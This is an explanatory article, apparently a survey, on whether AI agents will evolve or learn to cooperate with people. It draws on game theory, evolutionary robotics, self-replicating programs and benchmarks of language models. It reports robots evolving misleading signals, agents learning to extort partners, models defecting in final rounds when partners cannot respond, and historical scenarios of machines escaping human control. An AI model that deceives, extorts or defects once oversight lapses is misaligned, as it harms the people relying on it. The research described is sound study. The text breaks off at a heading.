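# Whether robots will learn to cooperate in time: the coevolution of humans and intelligent machines

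## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses actions. A minority have a physical or simulated body and are robots in the strict sense; the rest write software, answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. People build these agents, decide which ones to copy and pay for their electricity. People also rely on them for a growing share of their own work. Biologists, economists and computer scientists study whether the agents' behaviour will come to benefit people even where that puts the agents at a disadvantage, and whether this will happen while people can still correct what goes wrong. Most of the tools they use come from game theory and evolutionary biology and are older than AI.

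### Whether, with whom, and how soon

Will artificial agents cooperate at all? Cooperation here means giving something up to benefit others. Defection means benefiting from others' cooperation without giving anything up oneself. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser definition, under which agents cooperate whenever they find ways to improve their joint welfare. The narrower definition is more useful for this question because help that requires giving something up may not survive competition, whereas other help will survive almost any.

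It also matters whom they cooperate with. Dafoe and colleagues include people, machines and mixtures of the two, and they warn that agents can use cooperative skill to shut others out. For example, two pricing programs can cooperate by not undercutting each other, which leaves shoppers paying higher prices. How well machines treat each other is therefore weak evidence of how they will treat people. Cooperation among the people and firms that build machines raises a different problem, because a firm that delays a product for safety tests bears the cost of the delay while its rivals gain customers.

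Timing also matters, because helpful behaviour may come too late if it spreads only after people have lost their say over which AI systems get copied. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) build a mathematical model of two populations that shape each other. They treat whether helpful behaviour emerges, whether it persists and whether it is enough for humans to survive as separate problems. They find that AI systems may go on helping people to some degree even while the human population declines.

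"Survival" has two meanings. In the narrow sense, humanity survives if it does not go extinct. Lo and Zhao model this sense by tracking the size of the human population. In a wider sense, people survive only if they keep the power to shape their own future. Cattle, for example, are numerous but don't decide how they live. If machines kept people well fed but powerless, humanity would survive only in the narrow sense. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether humanity survived.

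### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The smallest example, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to inform on each other. Staying silent is cooperating, and confessing is defecting. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

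| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason correctly end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The exact numbers do not matter as long as the temptation payoff (5) is higher than the reward (3), the reward is higher than the punishment (1), and the punishment is higher than the "sucker" payoff (0).

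The argument also requires only each player's own ranking of the four outcomes, not a comparison of payoffs between players. The game can therefore be used when one player is a person and the other a program, without anyone having to say how much the program's gain is worth in human terms. The program doesn't have to want anything, either. In evolutionary versions of the game, the payoffs are rates of reproduction, and whatever scores higher becomes more common.

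### Why repetition changes the best choice

Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and let *w* be the probability that another round follows the current one. Suppose also that the other player follows the strategy game theorists call "grim", which is to cooperate until the partner defects once and then defect forever.

A player who always cooperates against grim earns 3 in every round, for an average total of 3/(1 − *w*). A player who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after it, for an average total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation does at least as well when *w* is one half or more. With *w* at 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and cooperating earns 30 against 14 for defecting. With *w* at 0.2, cooperating earns 3.75 against 5.25 for defecting.

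John Nash made the main points of this argument in his comments on a draft of Flood's report. He also distinguished an open-ended game from one whose length the players know. If everyone knows which round is the last, a calculating player defects in it because there is no later round in which the other player can respond. The same reasoning then leads to defection in the round before, and so on back to the first.

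Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The best reply to a partner who always defects is still to defect, so two permanent defectors have no reason to change. Repetition encourages cooperation only if the other side responds to what one does, which biologists call reciprocity. Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you, and indirect reciprocity means helping those with a reputation for helping others. Both require participants whom others can recognise later. An artificial agent that deals with each customer only once, under no lasting name, is therefore playing something close to the single-round game, however many customers it has.

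### The public goods game

Most of what people want from AI systems concerns larger groups than two. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used the standard laboratory version. Four players receive 20 tokens each. Every player decides, at the same time as the others, how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they gave. A player *i* who gives *g* tokens therefore earns:

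payoff of *i* = 20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total given by all four)

Each token a player gives returns 0.4 to that player and 1.6 to the whole group, so the player loses by giving it but the group gains. Any game of this form is a social dilemma if the return to the giver is below one and the return to the whole group is above one. The table shows what a player earns by giving all 20 tokens or none, when the other players give all of theirs or none.

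| Others who give everything | Earnings from giving 20 | Earnings from giving 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens is worth 12 more in every row. Yet four givers earn 32 each, and four keepers earn 20.

Players who cared only about their own money would give nothing from the start. Real players give more at first, but their contributions fall towards zero. In the tenth and final round, between 53 and 75 percent of Fehr and Gächter's subjects gave nothing, and the others gave little. When players could see who had given what and could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions held at between 50 and 95 percent of the tokens, and where conditions let a group settle on a common standard, 82.5 percent of players gave everything in the final round. Free riding made players angry, and they punished it even though punishing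 cost them money and the design left them no material gain from it.

People differ in how willing they are to cooperate. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, began by measuring how each participant would respond to others' contributions. In their first study, about 49 percent gave more when others gave more, and about 27 percent gave nothing whatever the others did. Cooperation tends to break down in such a mixed group, because the conditional givers stop when they see that others are not giving. But the free riders punished low contributors about as much as the givers did, so more people may be willing to enforce cooperation than to cooperate themselves. These experiments cannot show whether people would punish a machine in the same spirit, because every player was human.

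### Hamilton's rule and natural selection

Reciprocity explains help between parties that can answer each other. Animals also help relatives that never repay them, and William Hamilton gave the explanation in 1964. A gene that causes helping spreads when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring, and *r* is relatedness: roughly, how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. For full siblings *r* is one half. Giving up one offspring to help a sibling pays, in this accounting, if the sibling gains more than two.

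Two copies of one AI model have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In a population of differing models, their relatedness is therefore close to one, and under the rule selection could favour help between them even at a high cost. A model and a person share no such inheritance, so *r* is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero, and kinship gives no reason to expect help. Any evolutionary pressure towards helping people has to come from what people do in return. Lo and Zhao find a condition of the same form for that case, in which the accuracy of people's rewards roughly takes the place of relatedness.

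All this assumes that natural selection acts on AI systems. Selection requires copying, variation among the copies, inheritance of the variations, and differences in reproductive success that depend on them. If any of these is missing, nothing evolves. In their essay *Artificial Life*, the physicist Farmer and the lawyer Belin (1990) used the computer viruses of their day as a test case. A virus copied itself and stored its own description, but random changes to its code almost always broke it. Useful variation came from human programmers, so viruses did not evolve on their own.

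Current AI models come closer to meeting the conditions for evolution. Lo and Zhao describe a family of systems that share weights or a training recipe as a lineage. They argue that a lineage replicates when a company deploys it or trains a new model on its outputs. It varies through further training, and it competes with other lineages for computing power, capital and attention. No system has to intend to reproduce. But people do much of the copying and varying, so for now the process resembles dog breeding at least as much as evolution in the wild.

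### Coevolution

The French philosopher Alain wrote that the sea designs the fishing boats of Brittany, because badly made boats sink and nobody copies a boat that has sunk. Edward Ashford Lee, an engineer at Berkeley, opens his summary of *The Coevolution* for Rorotoko (2020) with this remark. It is a good example of selection without a designer, but the adaptation is one-sided, since the boats change to suit the sea and the sea does not change in response.

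Coevolution occurs when two populations change and each alters the pressures that shape the other. Lee's other example, Facebook, fits this definition much better than the boats do, because Facebook changes the habits of its users and designers, who then change Facebook. If only one side adapts, a forecaster can ask which behaviour suits a fixed environment and expect it to spread. A forecast of coevolution also has to consider how machines that suit what people reward now may change what people are willing or able to reward later.

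Human generations are long, so this change on the human side is mostly in habits, skills, laws and institutions rather than genes. Farmer and Belin call such cultural change Lamarckian, after the biologist who believed that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. They expected artificial life to evolve in the same quick way because its makers, and eventually the artificial organisms themselves, could rewrite its "genome" directly. Coevolution does not always benefit both populations. It can lead to mutualism, a lasting relation from which both gain, but it also occurs between predators and prey.

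### Butler, Farmer and Belin, and Lee

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the period, recounts that the English writer Samuel Butler got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it he proposed that machines had evolved through their usefulness to people, as plants and animals had through natural selection, and that people were building their own successors.

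Butler guessed that these successors would treat people kindly because machines need people to build, feed and repair them. A world without people would be as disastrous for machines as a world without animals would be for the British. People would live much as horses and dogs do, probably more comfortably than before. If survival is the only test, this is a good outcome for people. But the dependence would be complete only until machines developed reproductive organs, and Butler noted that people had an interest in giving them some. The letter is playful throughout and ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. Butler added that if anyone called this impossible, it only proved that people's servitude had already begun.

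Butler's reasoning has a gap apart from the condition he saw. Machines as a whole depend on people, but this does not give any particular machine an advantage from being kind. Lo and Zhao point out that a thriving human population may support all AI lineages alike, including those that contribute nothing, while only the helpful lineages bear the burden of helping. This is the public goods game again, with lineages as the players. For kindness to spread, people would have to direct their support to the machines that helped them.

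Farmer and Belin discussed the other weakness, the end of dependence. They expected artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years and thought economic incentives made them unavoidable. At first, people would modify the machines' designs to benefit both, an arrangement they called symbiotic. Later, the machines could take control of the design. In their worst case, people might agree to dismantle self-reproducing weapons and find that they no longer could. They urged action while people still determined the "form and innate drives" of such organisms. But they also thought humanity's successors might be wiser than humanity, and that it would be shallow to reject them without deeper thought. On this view, human extinction is not obviously the worst outcome.

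In *Are We Losing Control?*, an essay that followed his 2020 book, Lee argues that software engineers already act less as designers than as sources of mutation, because their tools and users determine more of the result than their decisions do. The technologies that succeed are those that propagate well. In his view, people never had control and so cannot lose it, but they can nudge the process, for example through laws about how people use technology as well as how companies make it. *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) adds that making every deliberate design decision ethically would give little assurance of a good result.

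He is nonetheless fairly hopeful. According to New Books Network's summary of *The Coevolution*, he thinks continuing symbiosis between culture and technology is more likely than the end of humanity, because people and digital systems depend on each other. This argument is close to Butler's and has the same gap, since a technology can spread successfully and depend entirely on its users without doing them any good.

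## How cooperation evolves in robots and simple programs

Butler could only guess how machines would behave if they evolved. Since the early 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics have bred robots over many generations, mostly in computer simulations, and recorded which behaviours spread. They can usually test Hamilton's rule more exactly than biologists can with animals, because they set how much a helper loses, how much others gain and how closely related the group is.

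### One cycle of selection

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe how researchers evolve robots. A small neural network controls each robot by converting sensor readings into wheel speeds. The robot's genome is the list of numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. In the first generation these numbers are random, so the robots' behaviour is too. The researchers score each robot's performance in trials. They copy the genomes of high scorers, swap sections between some pairs of copies, and change a few digits at random. The new genomes control the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

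Nobody programs the behaviour of evolved robots directly. In one experiment, the score rewarded efficient movement through a looping maze. Within a hundred generations, most robots avoided the walls. The best ones also drove with the side that had six distance sensors in front, rather than the side with two, and kept to about half their top speed. The score did not include direction, but robots that drove the other way hit more corners and left fewer copies of themselves. At higher speeds, the sensors updated too slowly to detect a wall in time.

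Helping can evolve in the same way. Floreano and Keller report an experiment with groups of ten robots and two sizes of token. A small token earned one point for the robot that delivered it. A large token needed at least two robots to push it and earned one point for everyone in the group. When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to push together in all 20 runs, but they gave up nothing to do it. When it held both sizes, unrelated robots specialised in the small tokens, while groups of clones mostly pushed the large ones, although this lowered the pushers' individual scores.

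### A test of Hamilton's rule

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on 200 simulated groups of eight robots. Each group had an arena with eight food items to push to a white wall. One output of each robot's neural network determined whether it kept or shared the reward for an item it delivered. If it kept the reward, it earned *c* points. If it shared, it earned nothing, and each of the other seven robots earned *b*/7. A genome's chance of entering the next generation was proportional to its robot's total score.

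Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing spreads when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. Waibel and colleagues set *r* by cloning. In their groups of eight, *r* is very nearly the chance that a robot's randomly chosen groupmate is its clone, averaged over all the members.

| Relatedness (*r*) | Make-up of each group of eight |
|---|---|
| 0 | Eight unrelated robots |
| about 0.25 | Three clones of one robot, three of another, two of a third |
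| about 0.5 | Six clones and two unrelated robots |
| about 0.75 | Seven clones and one unrelated robot |
| 1 | Eight clones |

In a group of seven clones and one outsider, with *c* at 1 and *b* at 4, *c*/*b* is 0.25. A clone that shares gives up 1 point, and each of the other seven robots gets 4/7 of a point. Six of them carry the sharer's genome, so copies of that genome gain 24/7, or about 3.4 points. If the outsider shares, copies of its genome gain nothing. The average gain over all eight robots is 3 points, which is exactly *r* × *b*. This is more than the 1 point given up, so sharing should spread. If the group is instead made up of three sets of clones, with three, three and two robots, and *c* is 3 while *b* is still 4, copies of the sharer's genome gain an average of 1 point for the 3 points given up, so sharing should disappear.

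Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five cost-benefit ratios, the lowest of them 0.01, and ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times for 500 generations. The robots began by sharing about half of their food because their genomes were random. As predicted, sharing rose towards 100 percent wherever *r* exceeded *c*/*b* and fell towards zero wherever *r* was lower. In the four combinations where the two were equal, the average stayed close to one half while separate runs drifted far apart, as the rule implies when selection favours neither choice. Hamilton's derivation assumes that single genes have small effects, but the rule predicted every outcome even though more than 40 percent of the single mutations tested in these robots changed foraging performance by over a quarter.

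The result for unrelated robots matters most for relations between machines and people, because they share no genome. At a ratio of 0.01, the others gained a hundred times what the sharer gave up, yet unrelated robots still evolved to share almost nothing. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a similar outcome in pairs. In all ten runs with random partners, robots evolved to help less often than they would have by accident, while robots paired with their own clones helped a great deal. But neither set of robots could remember past encounters, so no robot could return a favour or punish a refusal. The experiments therefore show how selection acts on help that cannot be repaid.

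### Signals that help and signals that mislead

Communication is harder to evolve than sharing because a signal is useless unless others respond to it in the right way. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. A light near the food guided the rest of the colony there, but it made the signaller more likely to lose its own place, because only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away.

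The researchers varied relatedness, using clones or unrelated robots. They also varied the unit of selection, copying either the best 20 percent of individual robots or every robot in the best 20 percent of colonies.

| | Best individuals copied | Best colonies copied |
|---|---|---|
| **Clones** | Helpful signals | Helpful signals |
| **Unrelated robots** | Misleading signals | Helpful signals |

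Unrelated robots also evolved to help one another when their colony succeeded or failed as a whole, so kinship was not essential. The most efficient colonies, though, were clones under colony selection. In 12 of the 20 runs with such colonies, robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison and almost always avoided blue light. Signalling near food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197, yet no colony changed systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have done worse, so the colonies that signalled near poison kept the less effective form of cooperation.

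Where the researchers copied the best individuals from unrelated colonies, robots lit up far from the food, and the colonies did worse than colonies with disabled lights. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, but more blue light came from the food because robots gathered there, so robots evolved to approach blue light. A robot that shone its own light elsewhere could then draw competitors away.

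Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this conflict generation by generation. They ranked the four quarters of a robot's view by brightness and measured how often the food lay in each. From these frequencies they calculated an index of information:

*I* = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4

Here *H* is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the food's position. The index is 0 if the light reveals nothing about where the food is, and 1 if it always reveals the direction. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell as robots evolved to keep their lights off near food.

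The robots never stopped lighting up near food entirely, however. As the lights became less informative, other robots responded to them less, so a robot lost less by lighting up near food, and selection against doing so weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. Some helpful behaviour can therefore persist among competitors because it harms the helper too little for selection to eliminate it. This is weak support for optimism, since the behaviour survived only where it gave other robots little help.

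Conflict can also prevent a stable outcome. Floreano and Keller describe populations of predator and prey robots that evolved against each other. The prey first fled at high speed, then evolved to wait and back away, and then to race along the walls. The predators evolved a counter to each tactic, and no strategy remained stable.

### Programs that copy themselves

In all of these experiments, researchers decided which genomes to copy. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) left the copying to the programs. They filled a simulated world with 16,384 strings of 32 random bytes and treated each as machine code for the Z80, an early microprocessor. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined two programs into one 64-byte tape and ran both. Each could read and rewrite the whole tape. The computer then cut the tape in half and returned the halves to the population. The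 computer never copied a program itself, so a program reproduced only if its code wrote itself over its partner.

Running an instruction uses one unit of energy. Every program receives 24 units per epoch and can save up to 255. When two programs meet, the one with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction. The STEAL instruction takes energy from the partner but destroys a fifth of it in the transfer. Suppose copying takes 11 instructions, the minimum for a hand-written program, and a theft takes 16 units. The table shows how one program's energy changes in one meeting.

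| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not steal** | +13 | −3 |
| **Steals** | +25.8 | +9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which stealing is defection. Jha and colleagues count a program as cooperative if it replicates without stealing. They acknowledge that this is a limited sense of cooperation, because a cooperative program still reproduces by erasing its partner's code, though it leaves the energy available for later computation.

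In runs of six million epochs, stealing stayed rare as self-replicating programs emerged from the random bytes. This happened even when the computer paired programs at random and the programs had no memory of earlier meetings, conditions under which defectors should win according to standard theory. In a separate test, the researchers switched off mutation and seeded 1 percent of a random population with working replicators and 1 percent with the STEAL instruction. Programs that stole survived but stayed below 20 percent.

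One reason is that a thief can run out of energy before it finishes copying itself. Let *ε* be the energy each program receives, *L* the number of instructions needed to copy, *δ* the amount taken with each instruction and *α* the fraction of it that reaches the thief. A pair with no savings starves before the thief has finished if

2*ε* < *L* × (1 + (1 − *α*) × *δ*)

With the values above, this happens once *δ* exceeds about 17. In the test without mutation, thieves did much worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. But waste cannot be the whole explanation. The formula implies that more efficient theft should be much safer, yet when Jha and colleagues varied *α* from 0.25 to 0.95, the average share of thieves stayed between 17 and 21 percent.

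Their other explanation is the timing of reproduction. In a simplified model with 1,000 agents, energy determined which member of a pair copied itself over the other. When the model compared their energy after they played, defectors could use what they had just gained to reproduce at once, and they took over. When it compared their energy before they played, cooperators took over under the same payoffs. When the timing rule could also evolve, cooperation won as long as mutual defection did not increase the pair's total energy. Timing could have a similar effect in the machine-code world, where programs copy and steal at the same time. In one recorded meeting, a program overwrote its partner's STEAL instructions while the partner was still stealing from it.

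Cooperation also extended to a simple joint task. Programs could earn energy by adding a private constant to their own input, or by computing the sum of both partners' inputs. Two programs that both solved the joint problem earned 144 units each, while two that both worked alone earned 120 each. If only one solved the joint problem, it earned 48 and its partner earned 168. The programs came to favour the joint problem after a temporary rise in stealing. They solved it more often when each met only its neighbours on a grid. Meeting only neighbours mattered even more when some places received much less energy than others, because randomly mixed populations then collapsed into simple programs with little energy.

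### What the experimenters chose

Cooperation can thus arise in machines without anyone programming it, but in these experiments people set the conditions that determined whether it did. In the signalling experiments, changing which robots the researchers copied turned misleading signals into helpful ones. Jha and colleagues similarly tested a variant with an added instruction for giving energy away. Stealing spread through much of the population when the energy for each instruction came from the running program, but sharing dominated when it came from the half of the tape that the instruction accessed. Because such a small change reversed the result, these experiments cannot establish that evolving machines generally tend to cooperate.

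Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, calls the standard method "robot husbandry", because experimenters select robots much as farmers select animals. He notes that the arenas are bare, and that a few hundred generations can improve a robot's design but not produce a fundamentally new one. The resemblance to farming is a serious objection to using these experiments to explain nature. It matters less for present AI systems, which people also select in much this way. But an open competition among AI systems would have no experimenter to adjust the scoring when deception appeared.

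These populations contained only robots or only programs, and no score included benefits or harms to humans. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Evolution* why that omission matters. Selection for a task favours whatever completes the task, so robots that need building material might evolve to dismantle houses for the stones. Cooperation among the robots would not prevent this, and Eiben and colleagues warn that even machines with only animal intelligence could do significant harm if they worked together efficiently, as ants and wasps do.

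## How learning agents and language models come to cooperate or defect

The robots and programs described so far changed from one generation to the next. Developers of current AI systems rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a single program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its parameters to make actions with higher rewards more likely. Reinforcement learning can produce cooperation, but agents that each learn only from their own reward often end up defecting.

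### Why reward-maximising agents drift into defection

Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each starts by cooperating half the time. If its partner cooperates with probability *p*, a program earns 3*p* on average by cooperating and 1 + 4*p* by defecting. Defecting always earns 1 + *p* more on average, so both programs learn to defect more often. As cooperation disappears, their average reward per round falls from 2.25 each towards 1, because each program's adjustments lower its partner's reward by more than they raise its own.

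Repetition could change this, because cooperation brings higher rewards when the partner reciprocates. But a partner with random starting parameters does not yet reciprocate, so the early rewards favour defection. Once both programs always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. An ordinary learner also treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, so it ignores how its own defections teach the partner to defect.

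In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested pairs of ordinary learners in a version of the game that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, the learners ended with an average score of −1.98 per round.

Language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots, start out more cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that cooperation survives further training. The researchers applied ordinary reinforcement learning to several open-source models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, rewarding each model only for its own score. In all three games, the models' average rewards converged to the level that greedy play produces. Greedy agents trained this way could also exploit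 GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that cooperated too readily.

### Accounting for how a partner learns

Foerster and colleagues proposed that an agent should look one step ahead, at what its partner is about to learn. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the two agents' parameters, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ the total rewards they can expect. An ordinary learner changes *θ*₁ in the direction that raises *V*₁ while *θ*₂ stays the same. Under the new method, called LOLA, agent 1 instead tries to maximise its reward after the partner has taken one learning step:

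*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η* ∇₂*V*₂

The symbol ∇₂ stands for the slope with respect to *θ*₂, and *η* is the size of the partner's step. For small steps, this gives the update rule

change in *θ*₁ = *δ* ∇₁*V*₁ + *δη* (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

where *δ* is the size of agent 1's own step. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how agent 1's reward changes when the partner's behaviour changes, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how agent 1's behaviour alters what the partner learns. Together they push agent 1 towards behaviour that teaches the partner to act in agent 1's interest. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that means making cooperation pay for the partner.

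Pairs of LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, with a probability of 81 percent, compared with 21 percent for ordinary learners. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to the score for full cooperation. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it scored −1.28 and its partner scored −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners, but the LOLA agent gained more.

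*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA is inconsistent, because each agent assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner even when the partner also uses LOLA. The computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore used a later method called Advantage Alignment, which strengthens an agent's actions that also benefit its partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and weakens them when it has done worse. Language models trained this way achieved higher joint payoffs in the three games, and greedy agents could not exploit them. But the training uses both agents' rewards, so competing companies would have to share information to apply it to each other's systems.

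An agent can also exploit how its partner learns. In one experiment from *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then reduced it further. The partner ended up with a payoff of 0.1, less than it would have earned if both had defected.

### Training with varied partners or shared rewards

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without any special rule for modelling their partners. The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy picked at random, and had to work out from its partner's moves which kind it faced. Agents trained on this mixture came to cooperate, while those that trained only against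 another learner, or knew from the start whom they faced, ended up defecting against each other.

An agent that faces varied partners does better if it adapts during a game. But a partner can extort an adaptive agent by making cooperation the agent's best reply while keeping most of the gain. When the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. They then paired two extorting agents, and each pressured the other into cooperating more, first within single games and then, through training, from one game to the next. This cooperation depends on both sides being able to apply pressure, so it gives little reason to expect cooperation with a partner who cannot.

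A more direct remedy is to reward each agent for the total both receive. In the game above, the total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. Cooperating adds 1 to the total when the partner cooperates and 3 when the partner defects, so it is always the better choice and the dilemma disappears. But an agent trained on this reward would keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, earning 0 while the partner earns 5. Piche and colleagues, who also considered this kind of reward, note that rational agents will exploit anyone who cooperates unconditionally. The total also includes only the parties the designer chose to count.

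### Whether reasoning makes language models less cooperative

Language models can play these games from written instructions, with no practice. Several 2025 results suggested that models become greedier when they reason more. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, play a single-round public goods game in groups of four. Making it reason through five or six steps first cut its cooperation rate by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it cooperated in only a third of trials. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared different models in public goods games with punishment. Models built to reason before answering contributed less than older kinds of model, and more of them free-rode.

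Newer models defect in single-round games even without reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and instructed each to maximise its own points. Its prisoner's dilemma is also a donation game, in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected in all four dilemmas, and Gemini did so with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games.

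More recent models do cooperate when the game is repeated, but mostly with generous partners. For *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionist was scripted to cooperate just enough to keep the model cooperating while earning more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionists.

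The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in only about 60 percent of these rounds, often because they were trying to match a partner's defection. The three newer models always cooperated. Newer models therefore seem to follow the payoffs more closely, which makes them less cooperative when defection has the higher payoff and more cooperative when it does not. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the newer models were also trained differently. The newer models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game when the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning.

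Some models withhold help even when helping would not disadvantage them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5-mini began to use the language of trade in a task with no market or money. The private reasoning of o3 contained 373 terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate". Incentives cannot explain this behaviour, so it probably comes from training.

### Differences between models, and the last round

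*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers. Most of its games last ten rounds. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated.

| | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
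| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Newer models cooperate more in some model families and less in others. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did.

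These percentages are rough. The largest models played only against fixed strategies, once per pairing, while most of the smaller ones also played against each other, so different partners may explain some of the gap. A model's cooperation rate can also differ between games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about 70 percent of the time in Affonso's games but defected in the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues.

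In the last round, the partner can no longer respond, so it is the closest these games come to a situation in which people have lost the power to correct a machine. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of the rounds up to the ninth and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more often than not in the tenth. In the 20-round games of de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 always cooperated in that round if the generous partner also had a good reputation, so the results for Google's models differ between the two studies. Models that do not know when the game will end have less reason to stop cooperating. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), where the researchers did not tell the models which round would be last, cooperation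 stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15.

Some open models cooperate with almost anyone. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners kept changing. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions, and a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent when partners changed. Cooperating this often makes the models good partners but also easy to exploit.

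The newest models tested in any of these games are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released newer ones, and cooperation rates have changed so much between generations that these results are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

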